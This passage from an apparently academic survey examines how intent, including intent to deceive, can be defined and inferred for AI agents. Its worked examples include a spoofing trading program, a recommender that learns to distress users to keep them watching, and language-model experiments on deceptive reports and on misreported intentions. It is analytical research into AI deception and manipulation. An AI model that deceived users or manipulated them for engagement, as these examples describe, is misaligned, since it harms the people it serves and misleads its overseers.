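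Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use the three-part definition to decide which research projects fall under a proposed system of safeguards. The definition has the advantage of covering deception without lies. In their own project with a deceptive game character, 95.8% of successful deceptions relied on misdirection rather than fabrication. However, they assess intent "at the design level", so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. This replaces the program's reasons with the designer's, so the self-taught spoofing program would not count as intending to deceive, because its designers wanted only profit. The approach also fits poorly with deception that nobody designed, which Starace and colleagues themselves regard as a serious problem.

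Other researchers leave intention out of their definitions of deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This definition is easier to test, but it could also cover an honest trading program whose withdrawn offers regularly mislead other traders to its benefit.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that deceptive-looking output is weak evidence of a deceptive mechanism. If a machine tossed one coin to decide whether to announce insider trading and another to decide whether to promise to admit it, a quarter of its statements would describe trading and concealment, although nothing in the machine selected concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two false reports by a trading model: denying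 a trade that took place, which protects its gains, and admitting to one that never happened, which does not. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, this is evidence that the benefit of misleading helps explain its preference. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the supposed mechanism, but also direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving.

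Shkolnikov's comparison resembles Ward and colleagues' test, since both look for the result that makes one choice better than another. Shkolnikov adds that even a preference for profitable deception does not show that the model developed the strategy independently, because its prompt or training may have supplied it. That matters for assigning responsibility to whoever wrote the prompt, but the model can still directly intend the result, just as a hired killer intends the victim's death even if someone else chose the victim and planned the shot.

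## Means, side effects and the boundary of direct intent

A hired killer may care only about his fee, but he intends the victim's death because it is his means of earning that fee. He may also foresee that the bullet will pass through the victim and wound a bystander, but the wound does not help him earn the fee. A definition of direct intent has to include the death but not the wound.

### Why intent extends to means

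In the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises it, a desire describes a state an agent may prefer, while an intention is a commitment that limits what the agent goes on to consider. Someone who intends to fly from London to Los Angeles tomorrow stops thinking about other trips and looks for a ticket. She checks that her payment went through, and tries another card if it didn't. She may also know that she is taking the last seat from someone on the waiting list, but she makes no effort to stop that person from travelling.

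In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built a formal logic on Bratman's ideas. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), agents in this logic track whether their attempts succeed, but need not intend every side effect they expect.

English law treats means in the same way. In *R v Smith* (1960), a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. He needed a corrupt bargain to have something to expose. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, although his further aim was good. The report of *Inferenta v R* (1972), a bribery case in the Bahamas Court of Appeal, cites *Smith* for the rule that "corruptly" means with the intent of entering into a corrupt bargain.

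### When there is more than one route

Ashton's companion definition has four clauses. An agent D has means-end intent towards X = x through actions a if:

- D directly intends some other result Y = y by performing a series of actions a⁺.
- The actions a cause X = x.
- The actions a are part of a⁺.
- X = x is necessary for Y = y.

The spoofing program's end is the cheap purchase, and the result in question is the fall in price. The clause on causation excludes things the program needs but doesn't cause, such as the exchange being open. Under the next clause, a single step of the plan, here the sell order, can produce the means. The last clause excludes side effects. The program needs the price to fall in order to buy at a lower price, but it doesn't need a newspaper to report the fall. Ashton treats a result that meets all four clauses as equivalent in culpability to a directly intended one.

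As worded, the clauses concern what actually causes a result and what is actually necessary for it, but intent depends on the agent's beliefs. If the mayor was about to confess anyway, the bribe wasn't necessary to expose him, but the man still intended the bribe because he thought it was necessary. When applying the clauses, Ashton asks what the algorithm *believes* is necessary.

The word "necessary" causes more trouble when there are two ways to reach the same end. Suppose the man could have exposed the corruption by bribing either the mayor or the town clerk. Neither bribe was necessary, so by a strict reading he didn't intend the one he paid, and anyone with a second way to commit a crime could use the same defence.

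One repair is to hold the agent's choice fixed. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) counts one event as a but-for cause of another, given the option the agent chose, if both happen and preventing the first would prevent the second. If we hold fixed the man's choice to bribe only the mayor, he would have had nothing to expose if the mayor had refused. But if he had bribed both officials at once, either acceptance would have given him something to expose, so neither would pass the test alone. The two acceptances would then have to be tested together, as the counterfactual definitions do for Louis, who wanted two people dead.

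Ward and colleagues avoid the word "necessary" by asking which results give the agent a reason for its choice. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and prevent its own shutdown. It intends each step because it could skip that step if the result were guaranteed anyway.

The same reasoning works for the bribe. Suppose exposing the corruption is worth 10 to the man, bribing the mayor costs him 1 and bribing the clerk costs him 2:

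| Plan | Value | Value if the mayor takes a bribe anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe the mayor, then tell a newspaper | 9 | 9 |
| Bribe the clerk, then tell a newspaper | 8 | 8 |
| Tell a newspaper without bribing anyone | 0 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If someone else was certain to bribe the mayor, the man would do better to go straight to the newspaper. He therefore intends the mayor to take the bribe, even though he could have bribed the clerk instead.

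This verdict depends on the reference set, however. If the only alternative is doing nothing, guaranteeing that the mayor takes a bribe doesn't make that alternative any better, because nobody would tell the newspaper. Guaranteeing the exposure makes doing nothing worth 10, so by that comparison the man intends only the exposure. To detect that an agent intends a particular means, an investigator has to include in the reference set the plan that leaves out only that step.

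### Oblique intent

Jeremy Bentham coined the term "oblique" for the intent behind foreseen side effects. In his example, a hunter shoots at a stag, knowing that his arrow is just as likely to hit King William II. Bentham concluded that if the arrow kills the king, the killing is obliquely intentional.

Modern English law requires much more than an even chance. Under *R v Woollin* (1999), a jury in a murder trial may not infer intent from foresight unless death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realised this. The insurance bomber meets this test if he knows his bomb is reliable. The hunter would be reckless at most.

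If the bomb is unreliable, the deaths are unlikely, but the bomber knows that people will die if he achieves his purpose. A formula from the Law Commission covers him because it includes results that would occur in the ordinary course of events if he succeeded in that purpose. The American Model Penal Code would not cover him, because its test is whether he knows that his conduct is practically certain to cause the result.

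Ashton's definition accepts either kind of certainty. An agent D obliquely intends X = x through actions a if:

- D intends some other result Y = y through a.
- Y = y is not the opposite of X = x, or of anything X = x requires.
- By D's own estimate, a will almost certainly cause X = x, or would almost certainly do so if Y = y came about.

The middle clause exempts results that the agent is trying to avoid, so a surgeon who attempts a nearly hopeless operation does not obliquely intend the patient's death. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argued for such an exemption with the example of a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the child would otherwise die in the fire. Ashton's wording apparently exempts the child's death but not the injuries, because the father is trying to make the child survive, and a child can survive with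 broken bones. The father may therefore need a separate excuse for the injuries, such as the defence of necessity. Ashton accepts that there are some cases that no theory of intent can handle.

Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors proposed two counterfactual definitions that treated side effects simply as unintended. In 2021 Ashton added oblique intent to these definitions. Under both definitions, the insurance bomber with a single policy directly intends the payout but not the deaths.

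The addition then compares two probabilities with a threshold C, such as 0.99. He obliquely intends the deaths if either of these holds:

P(deaths, if he plants the bomb) > C

P(deaths, if he plants the bomb and gets the payout) > C

Suppose a man plants a bomb on a plane to collect a payout that he gets only if the plane explodes. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the probability that planting it causes deaths is 0.015. But the probability of deaths given that he gets the payout is 1, so he obliquely intends them however high the probability threshold is set.

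Neither formula contains the agent's utilities, so an investigator who knows that a program intended something, but not the exact utility it assigned to it, may find oblique intent easier to establish than direct intent. But the formulas are too broad, because they measure how probable a result is, not whether the agent causes it. If the model has a variable for whether the sun rises tomorrow, the bomber obliquely intends the sunrise under the formulas. Ashton's definition in words excludes the sunrise because it requires the action to cause the side effect, and the formulas need the same requirement.

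The formal version also changes the exemption by requiring the side effect to involve different variables from the intended result. This protects the surgeon if one variable records whether the patient lives or dies. If the modeller instead records the aim as "tumour removed", the patient's death is a separate variable and the surgeon is no longer protected.

### Users who must be distressed, and users who merely will be

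Ashton illustrates the boundary of direct intent with a video platform whose recommender is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise time spent on the site. It learns that upsetting videos make some users "hyper-engaged", watching for hours. In one version, users have to be distressed to become hyper-engaged. In the other, something else about the videos, such as their suspense, keeps users watching, and distress is an almost certain side effect.

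Suppose a hyper-engaged user is worth 10 to the recommender and any other user is worth 2. Upsetting videos distress practically everyone and make half of the users hyper-engaged, so they are worth 6 on average:

| | Distress keeps users watching | Suspense keeps users watching |
|---|---|---|
| Upsetting videos | 6 | 6 |
| Calm videos | 2 | 2 |
| Calm videos, but users are distressed anyway | 6 | 2 |
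| Upsetting videos, but nothing distresses users | 2 | 6 |

The first two rows are the same for both recommenders, so both show upsetting videos and harm the same number of people. Only the first recommender directly intends the distress, because if users were distressed anyway, calm videos would serve it just as well. The second obliquely intends it, and both directly intend hyper-engagement.

Ashton argues that the second recommender does not directly intend the user's distress because it would not be disappointed by a calm user who was still hyper-engaged. Taken alone, this reason would also clear the first recommender, which would do just as well with a calm user who watched for hours, if such a user could exist. No agent loses anything by achieving its end without the means. The last row of the table avoids this mistake because it supposes that the distress is prevented and lets hyper-engagement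 change as a result.

By Ashton's definition, whether the recommender obliquely intends distress does not depend on how often it succeeds. Suppose distress came only from watching for hours, and only 10% of users watched that long. Distress would then be unlikely overall but almost certain whenever the recommender succeeded. The recommender would still obliquely intend the distress, although it would not meet the Model Penal Code's test for knowledge.

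Whether the difference matters legally depends on what the rule requires the agent to intend. Ashton applies the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques used "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause harm. If hours of compulsive watching count as distorted behaviour, both recommenders have the required purpose, because the harm only has to be likely. A ban on showing videos in order to distress people would apply only to the first recommender.

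### The trolley and the loop

In the ordinary trolley case, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it kills one man. In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main track before reaching the five, who survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop case.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition explains part of the difference. Suppose saving the five is worth 50 to the agent, the man's death is worth −10 and pulling the lever costs 1. Pulling it is then worth 39 in both cases. The agent intends to affect whatever would make it at least as good to leave the lever alone:

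| Guaranteed without pulling the lever | Ordinary case | Loop case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The five survive | 50 | 50 |
| The trolley hits the man | −10 | 40 |
| The man dies | −10 | −10 |

In the ordinary case, the agent intends only to save the five. In the loop case, the agent also intends the trolley to hit the man, but still doesn't intend him to die, because the five would still be saved if he stopped the trolley and survived.

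If the modeller uses a single variable for the man being hit and dying, the agent now intends his death, because guaranteeing that combined event stops the trolley and is worth 40. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this model appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

People's intuitions are an unreliable guide to which model to use, because disapproval affects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Some would say that a person who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower intends his death, but would not say this of someone who does it to save five people, even though the workman's death is not a means to saving either the flower or the people.

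### If the victims only need to seem dead

The loop case is an example of what philosophers call the problem of closeness, which they discuss mainly in connection with the principle of double effect. This principle holds that causing a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end is sometimes permissible even when causing it as a means would not be. In the standard example, a terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that this will kill just as many civilians.

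Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, argued that even the terror bomber need not intend the deaths. She needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, and her plan would have worked just as well if they then came back to life.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* answers that the bomber chooses to make the civilians seem dead by killing them. In a causal model, the bomb causes the deaths, the deaths make the civilians seem dead, and this demoralises the enemy. If we prevent the deaths and let the effects follow, the civilians no longer seem dead and the plan fails. Their deaths are therefore a means in this model, like the distress that keeps users watching.

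Bennett's example can still hold despite this answer if we represent death with two variables. One records whether the bodies are lifeless until the war ends, and the other whether they stay lifeless afterwards. Only the first helps to demoralise the enemy, so the bomber intends the civilians to be lifeless until the war ends but doesn't intend them to stay lifeless after that.

Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* had already discussed a case in which the simple answer fails without any such splitting. A fat man leading a party out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth while floodwater rises behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they want only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Blowing him up would clear the exit, and his death would contribute nothing further.

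| Case | The agent intends the death if the model has | The agent does not if the model separates |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | "hit and killed" | being hit from dying |
| Terror bomber | "dead" | being lifeless for now from being dead for good |
| Cave | "blown up and killed" | being blown up from dying |

Foot thought the cavers' argument ridiculous. In a similar case, where a surgeon crushes an unborn child's skull, she held that the crushing and the death are "much too close" to treat separately. But she asked what the criterion of closeness could be.

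One candidate rule merges any two events that the agent believes always occur together. That would abolish the distinction between direct and oblique intent. The insurance bomber intends the explosion as a means and believes that it will certainly kill the passengers, so under this rule he would directly intend their deaths. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) likewise argues that, in a logic of intention, intending one thing should not imply intending another just because the agent knows that the two are equivalent.

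*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) proposes a test that avoids such fine distinctions by removing people or objects instead of events. An effect is a side effect if the agent could still achieve the end without the people or objects involved in it. Without the man on the track, the trolley in the loop would kill the five, so his death is a means. Without passengers, the insurance bomber would still collect, so their deaths are a side effect. Without civilians, the terror bomber would have nobody to make seem dead, so their deaths are a means. But the test wrongly classifies the fat man's death in the cave as a side effect, since the party could leave easily if he weren't there. It also counts too much as a means. If the civilians' deaths orphan their children, the orphaning involves the civilians and so counts as a means too.

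Simply declaring close effects intended also creates a problem. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) points out that anyone who does this for the terror bomber may have to do the same for a person who kills an attacker in self-defence. Many defenders of double effect want to say that this person intends only to incapacitate the attacker.

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) revised the doctrine of double effect so that it counts against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them, even if the agent doesn't intend the harm itself. His version counts against the cavers' choice because they intend to do something to the fat man with their dynamite, and it kills him.

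Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, object that Quinn's rule covers too much. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library without Sam there, so he lies to send Sam to a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in his plan, and Sam died as a result. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the exact aspect of the plan that served Jack's purpose, which was Sam's absence from the library. But then the terror bomber would again fall outside the rule, because she needed the civilians only to seem dead. Requiring the agent to foresee the harm would exclude Jack more simply. Even so, Quinn's rule would identify harms that are hard to justify, not results that the agent aims at.

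The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear resolution of the problem has emerged. English murder law largely doesn't need one, because the cavers know that the man will die and oblique intent can be enough. The problem matters more for offences that require a purpose, such as spoofing. If a bank's trading program makes its bait orders unavailable by cancelling them, cancellation is a means. The bank might argue that the program needs the orders only to be unavailable when a buyer arrives, whether or not they are cancelled. To support that argument, it would have to split cancellation into two parts, withdrawing the orders for now and never restoring them. The statute refers only to an intent to cancel, so an investigator who applies it has no reason to define the variables that finely.

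## Inferring intent from behaviour

A regulator who suspects a bank's trading program of spoofing may be unable to read the program's values or beliefs. The bank may refuse access, or the program may be a neural network in which nobody can identify them. The regulator might still be able to run the program in a simulated market, or at least study its trading record on the exchange.

### Guaranteeing a result and watching for a change

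Ward and colleagues offer a second version of their definition for such cases. Under their subjective definition, an agent intends a result if guaranteeing that result would make another policy just as good for the agent. The behavioural version instead requires that the agent actually adopt another policy when the result is guaranteed. If Alice stops watering her plants once they are certain to grow anyway, she was watering them to make them grow.

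The formal version treats the agent as a *policy oracle* Γ, a function that takes a causal model of the environment and returns the policy the agent would follow there. Let M be the environment as it stands, and let π = Γ(M) be the agent's policy in it. The agent behaviourally intends to cause a result if, for some set of variables Y that includes the one in question,

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with each variable in Y fixed, in its chosen settings, at the value π would give it)

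As in the subjective version, the definition requires that no smaller set of variables or settings be enough. M now describes the world as it is, because the investigator intervenes there. The definition contains no utilities and needs no reference set, since the agent picks the alternative itself.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent meets two assumptions:

- It is *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy has the highest possible expected utility under every intervention.
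- It chooses π over an alternative π̂ only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing results π would produce anyway does not change what π is worth. If an optimal agent then switches to π̂, π̂ must now be worth at least as much as π, which is the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, if the guarantee makes π̂ better than π, an optimal agent will switch. If the guarantee only makes them equal, optimality allows either choice, but under the second assumption the agent gives up π.

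Such ties are common. Once users who prefer drama were guaranteed to watch, always showing comedy was exactly as good for the recommender as showing addictive content. A recommender that sticks to its routine in a tie would keep showing addictive content, so the behavioural test would miss its intent. An investigator can avoid this by adding a small penalty to the original policy, which gives the agent a reason to drop that policy when it no longer offers any benefit.

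The assumption of optimality is harder to satisfy. A frozen Q-learner that can't detect the guarantee will keep acting as before, whatever its aims. An agent that is far from optimal may also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to its aims. If a simulated market holds the price down artificially, the trading program may receive inputs unlike any in its training and start trading erratically. The definition counts that as a change of policy, and therefore as intent. It also covers devices as simple as a thermostat, which behaviourally intends a warm room because it switches the heating off if somebody else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition is very broad, and add that it is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a utility maximiser.

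### Putting a coin in the agent's path

Ward and colleagues applied their test to two CoinRun agents. The first had learned to run to the end of the level and still did so when the coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The second, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They did not check every set of results that includes the coin, which would be infeasible, so they showed only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy.

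But putting a coin in front of an agent does not guarantee that the agent gets it, because the agent still has to touch it. To guarantee the coin, a level would have to credit the agent with it whatever the agent did. Presumably neither agent was trained on such levels, so their reactions would be weak evidence of what they wanted.

Moving the coin is closer to Duff's second counterfactual, that the agent would switch to another action if that action seemed likely to achieve the result much more efficiently. The agent trained with varied coins passes, because it goes wherever the coin is. A coin straight ahead is a poor test of the other agent, because running to the coin and running to the end of the level begin in the same way. The levels with coins in random places are better evidence, because the agent generally ran to the end without collecting them. The verdicts on both agents therefore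 look right, although the experiment did not guarantee them.

### Guarantees written into a prompt

In 2024, Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. They treated the prompt as the model's environment and guaranteed a result by writing it into the prompt. They counted a change in the meaning of the reply as evidence of intent.

In one case, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When GPT-4 was also told in the prompt that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

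In another case, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". Asked for a breakfast suggestion, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that this was a great choice. If the user had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. This control shows that the model was not just reacting to the name of a fruit. GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It then tried to get the user to say "monkey" and, once the user had done so, moved on to "banana", as an agent should when "monkey" is only a means.

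The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the extra sentence named it, just as Louis did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. In that case it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have understood the text already, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, in which case they think teaching the user may have been intentional. On either explanation, the extra sentence changed something besides the result it was supposed to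 guarantee. An investigator could check this with a prompt in which the user says they do *not* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 refused that too, the first refusal would be a reaction to the name of the explosive, so it would not be evidence of whether GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

Later experiments show how much such controls matter. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning about moves on a grid at 240 points and added a sentence. One version said that the model's second choice was the correct move. The paper analysed the 201 cases in which that choice differed from the move the model eventually made. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the sentence always switched its preference to the suggested move. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence did so 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence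 that named no move changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. One changed reply is therefore weak evidence of intent. The investigator should run each prompt many times and check that the guarantee changes the reply much more often than a similar sentence that guarantees nothing.

Researchers can also change what a model believes without changing the prompt. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that injected conflicting beliefs into a model's hidden states, such as "New York" where it would have answered "Paris". This made the model defer more to the prompt's instruction on whether to trust the user or itself. The same technique might one day make a model believe that an ambulance is coming without giving it any new words to react to. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, and this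 experiment concerned factual answers, not aims.

Asking the model what it intended is easier, but its answer can be wrong. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a word into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model typically answered, correctly, that it had not. But when they also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier internal activity, it claimed that it had. The answer therefore seems to depend partly on that earlier activity, which makes it better than a guess. It is still poor evidence in a dispute, because the model claimed an intention that the researchers had planted.

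### How close the agent comes to making the result as likely as possible

Guaranteeing a result can be difficult in a physical environment. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, instead compare the agent with other agents that might have been in its place. Their *intention quotient* ρ for a state is

ρ = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

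where P is the probability that the agent reaches the result from that state, and Pmin and Pmax are the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set could achieve. Suppose a careful driver would hit a pedestrian with probability 0.1, a driver trying to hit him would succeed with probability 0.9, and the car under investigation would hit him with probability 0.7. The car's quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

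The denominator, here 0.8, is the *scope of agency*. If it is small, the agent could hardly have affected the outcome, so its choices are weak evidence of intent. For a whole sequence of events, the scope of agency is the plain average over all states, while the quotient gives more weight to states where the agent had more influence. In their experiment, Cano Córdoba and colleagues drew a conclusion only if the scope of agency was at least 0.5. They then took a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour, and left all other cases undecided. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, describes these thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests stricter ones for criminal cases than for civil ones.

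In a test of the method, a simulated car hit a pedestrian at a crossing where the road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18 because even a careful driver would probably have hit the pedestrian. The program then generated similar scenarios, five at a time, varying where the road was slippery and by how much, how readily the pedestrian stepped out, and whether the truck was there. After 20 scenarios, the average scope of agency reached the threshold and the quotient was 0.84, so these results counted as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian.

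They compared this driver with two others, and the thesis explains what each was built to do:

| Driver | Scenarios used | Scope of agency | Quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.64 | 0.53 | Undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Non-intentional |

The verdicts match the designs, although three hand-built drivers on one street are a small test. The thesis suggests comparing the method's verdicts with people's judgments as a next step.

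The thesis also suggests that recklessness will appear as a middling quotient, as it does for the driver that ignores the pedestrian. But the thesis also says that an agent that intends a result may fall short of the maximum because its training stopped early, it is balancing several goals, or it learned in a slightly different environment. An incompetent would-be killer could therefore score the same 0.53 as the driver. Recklessness in law also depends on what the agent is aware of, which the quotient does not measure.

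### A perfect score for a side effect

A high quotient does not establish that the agent wants the result. Suppose we compare the garden robot's two routes from the shed, cutting across the flower bed and taking the path. Both always lead to the house, but only the shortcut crushes flowers. The robot takes the shortcut because it is quicker:

| Result | Pmin | Pmax | P | Scope of agency | Quotient |
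|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot crushes flowers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot reaches the house | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The method gives the strongest possible evidence that the robot intends to crush flowers, which earns it nothing, and no evidence that it intends to reach the house, which is its goal. Adding a policy of staying in the shed gives the house a quotient of 1, but the goal then has the same score as the side effect.

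We can distinguish a robot that wants to get home quickly from one that wants to crush flowers by moving the flowers from the bed to the edge of the path, where only a robot on the path would crush them. The first robot still cuts across the bed and scores 0 for crushing flowers, while the second switches to the path and scores 1. But when Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate scenarios by varying the surroundings, they keep the original sequence of events and require it to end in the same result. Their program would discard this scenario because the robot's original route no longer crushes any flowers. An expert would have to add it by hand, which their method allows.

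The same problem arises for the two trading programs that each cancel 95 of their 100 orders. If other policies could have cancelled all of them or none, both programs have a quotient of 0.95 for cancellation. The quotient can distinguish the programs if it is calculated only for moments when a buyer is approaching and the price has not moved. If the spoofing program cancels 95% of its orders in those moments and the honest one cancels 10%, their quotients are 0.95 and 0.10. But choosing those moments requires a hypothesis about why a spoofer cancels.

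The quotient also does not account for mistakes. In an example from the thesis, a car's camera misreads speed limits of 30 km/h as 80, so the car speeds up to 80 in slow areas. The quotient classes this as intentional speeding, although the car is trying to obey the limit. The thesis argues that such a systematic flaw is functionally equivalent to intentional speeding for other road users. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but direct intent depends on the agent's own beliefs. If clearer signs made the car slow down, that would be strong evidence that it had not been aiming to speed.

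### When the investigator can only watch

Computing the quotient requires the agent's policy and an accurate model of its environment. The method in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) requires only a record of what the agent did. An observer sorts the recorded situations into simple types, such as "holding soup, facing the serving counter", and counts how often each action leads from one type to another. The observer then guesses what the agent might desire. The strength of an intention in a situation is the probability, estimated from these counts, that the agent will go on to fulfil that desire. The observer disregards intentions weaker than a chosen *commitment threshold*.

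The method was tested on agents that cook and deliver onion soup in the video game Overcooked. In one situation, an agent's intention to deliver soup had a strength of 0.82. The method can also show that a guess about an agent's desires was wrong. In one kitchen, for example, an agent often put onions in pots but never delivered soup when it had the chance. Another agent never got into a position to fulfil any of the guessed desires, so its behaviour remained unexplained.

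A strong intention in this sense is a reliable prediction, and people can predict much that an agent does not want. If the observer guesses that the garden robot desires to crush flowers, the strength of that intention is 1 at the shed. The method also has no scope of agency to exclude results that would have happened whatever the agent did. A threshold of 0.5 would wrongly exclude the distant assassin, who has only a 1% chance of success. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues partly address this by also measuring whether an action raises the probability of fulfilling the desire, which would explain why somebody buys a lottery ticket. They acknowledge that an observer cannot use their graphs to answer counterfactual questions, such as why the agent did not do something else, and the observer needs those answers to distinguish an aim from a side effect.

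In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts propose five measures of how an agent's actions relate to its surroundings and to its past actions, without guessing at its desires. One is high if the agent's earlier actions help to predict its next one, as they would for an agent carrying out a plan. Another is high if the agent does something that its surroundings made less likely, like a commuter who walks past a $20 bill on the way to work. No single measure is enough, since an agent that chose by throwing dice would score highly on the measure of competing options. The measures also reveal little about what the goal is, so they might show that a trading program acts with *some* purpose but not that its purpose is to cancel orders.

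Bellot and colleagues prove that some questions about an agent cannot be answered from its past behaviour, however much of it we observe. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observed it. If such an agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but not how, we cannot rule out any decision from its past behaviour. The same is true if the agent has learned to pursue a substitute for the goal we measure and we don't know how closely the two are related. In their medical example, they could not rule out either treatment even when assuming that meeting the measured goal also meets the substitute at least 90% of the time.

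They also consider whether an AI "intends" to be fair, meaning that, according to its own model, a person's outcome would be the same if that person belonged to another group. Suppose the average outcome for people in similar circumstances is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's record is consistent with a belief that changing the person's group would alter this average by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always includes 0, so behaviour alone can never show that an AI intends to be unfair in this sense.

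This result concerns what the AI believes would have happened to a person, not its reason for a decision. A lender that can run its program can change an applicant's recorded group, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent in several altered environments narrows the range of choices it might make in a new one. A regulator who can run the trading program in many simulated markets is therefore much better placed to predict its choices than one who has only the exchange's records.

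### Goal-directedness as evidence in court

Courts already infer people's intent from conduct, and *Operational Agency* proposes a similar method they could use for AI. The method uses a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. It is meant to trace fault to the people who built or used the system, without making the AI itself a defendant.

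Under this proposal, courts would look for goal-directedness in technical records such as reward functions and the data used to fine-tune a model. A reward for getting round copyright protection would be direct evidence of a specific intent to infringe. A broad instruction to maximise user engagement whatever the consequences, which foreseeably leads to harmful content, might be evidence only of recklessness or negligence.

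The reward function is sound evidence of the intent of the designer, who chose it for a reason, but much weaker evidence of the program's intent, because the program may have learned to aim at something else, as the CoinRun agent did. A court that read only the trading program's reward function would find an ordinary commercial purpose even if the program had learned to spoof.

The proxy for foresight may be more useful against the bank. *Operational Agency* argues that developers should not be able to call an outcome unforeseeable if their own system's logs recorded a prediction of it. The bank would find it hard to claim that it could not have known if the trading program's logs recorded a prediction that its large sell orders would push the price down, or if tests before release showed that the program cancelled whenever a buyer approached. Such records would be evidence of the bank's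 knowledge or carelessness. To establish that the program placed its orders in order to cancel them, the court would still need to know how it behaves when cancelling no longer helps it to buy cheaply.
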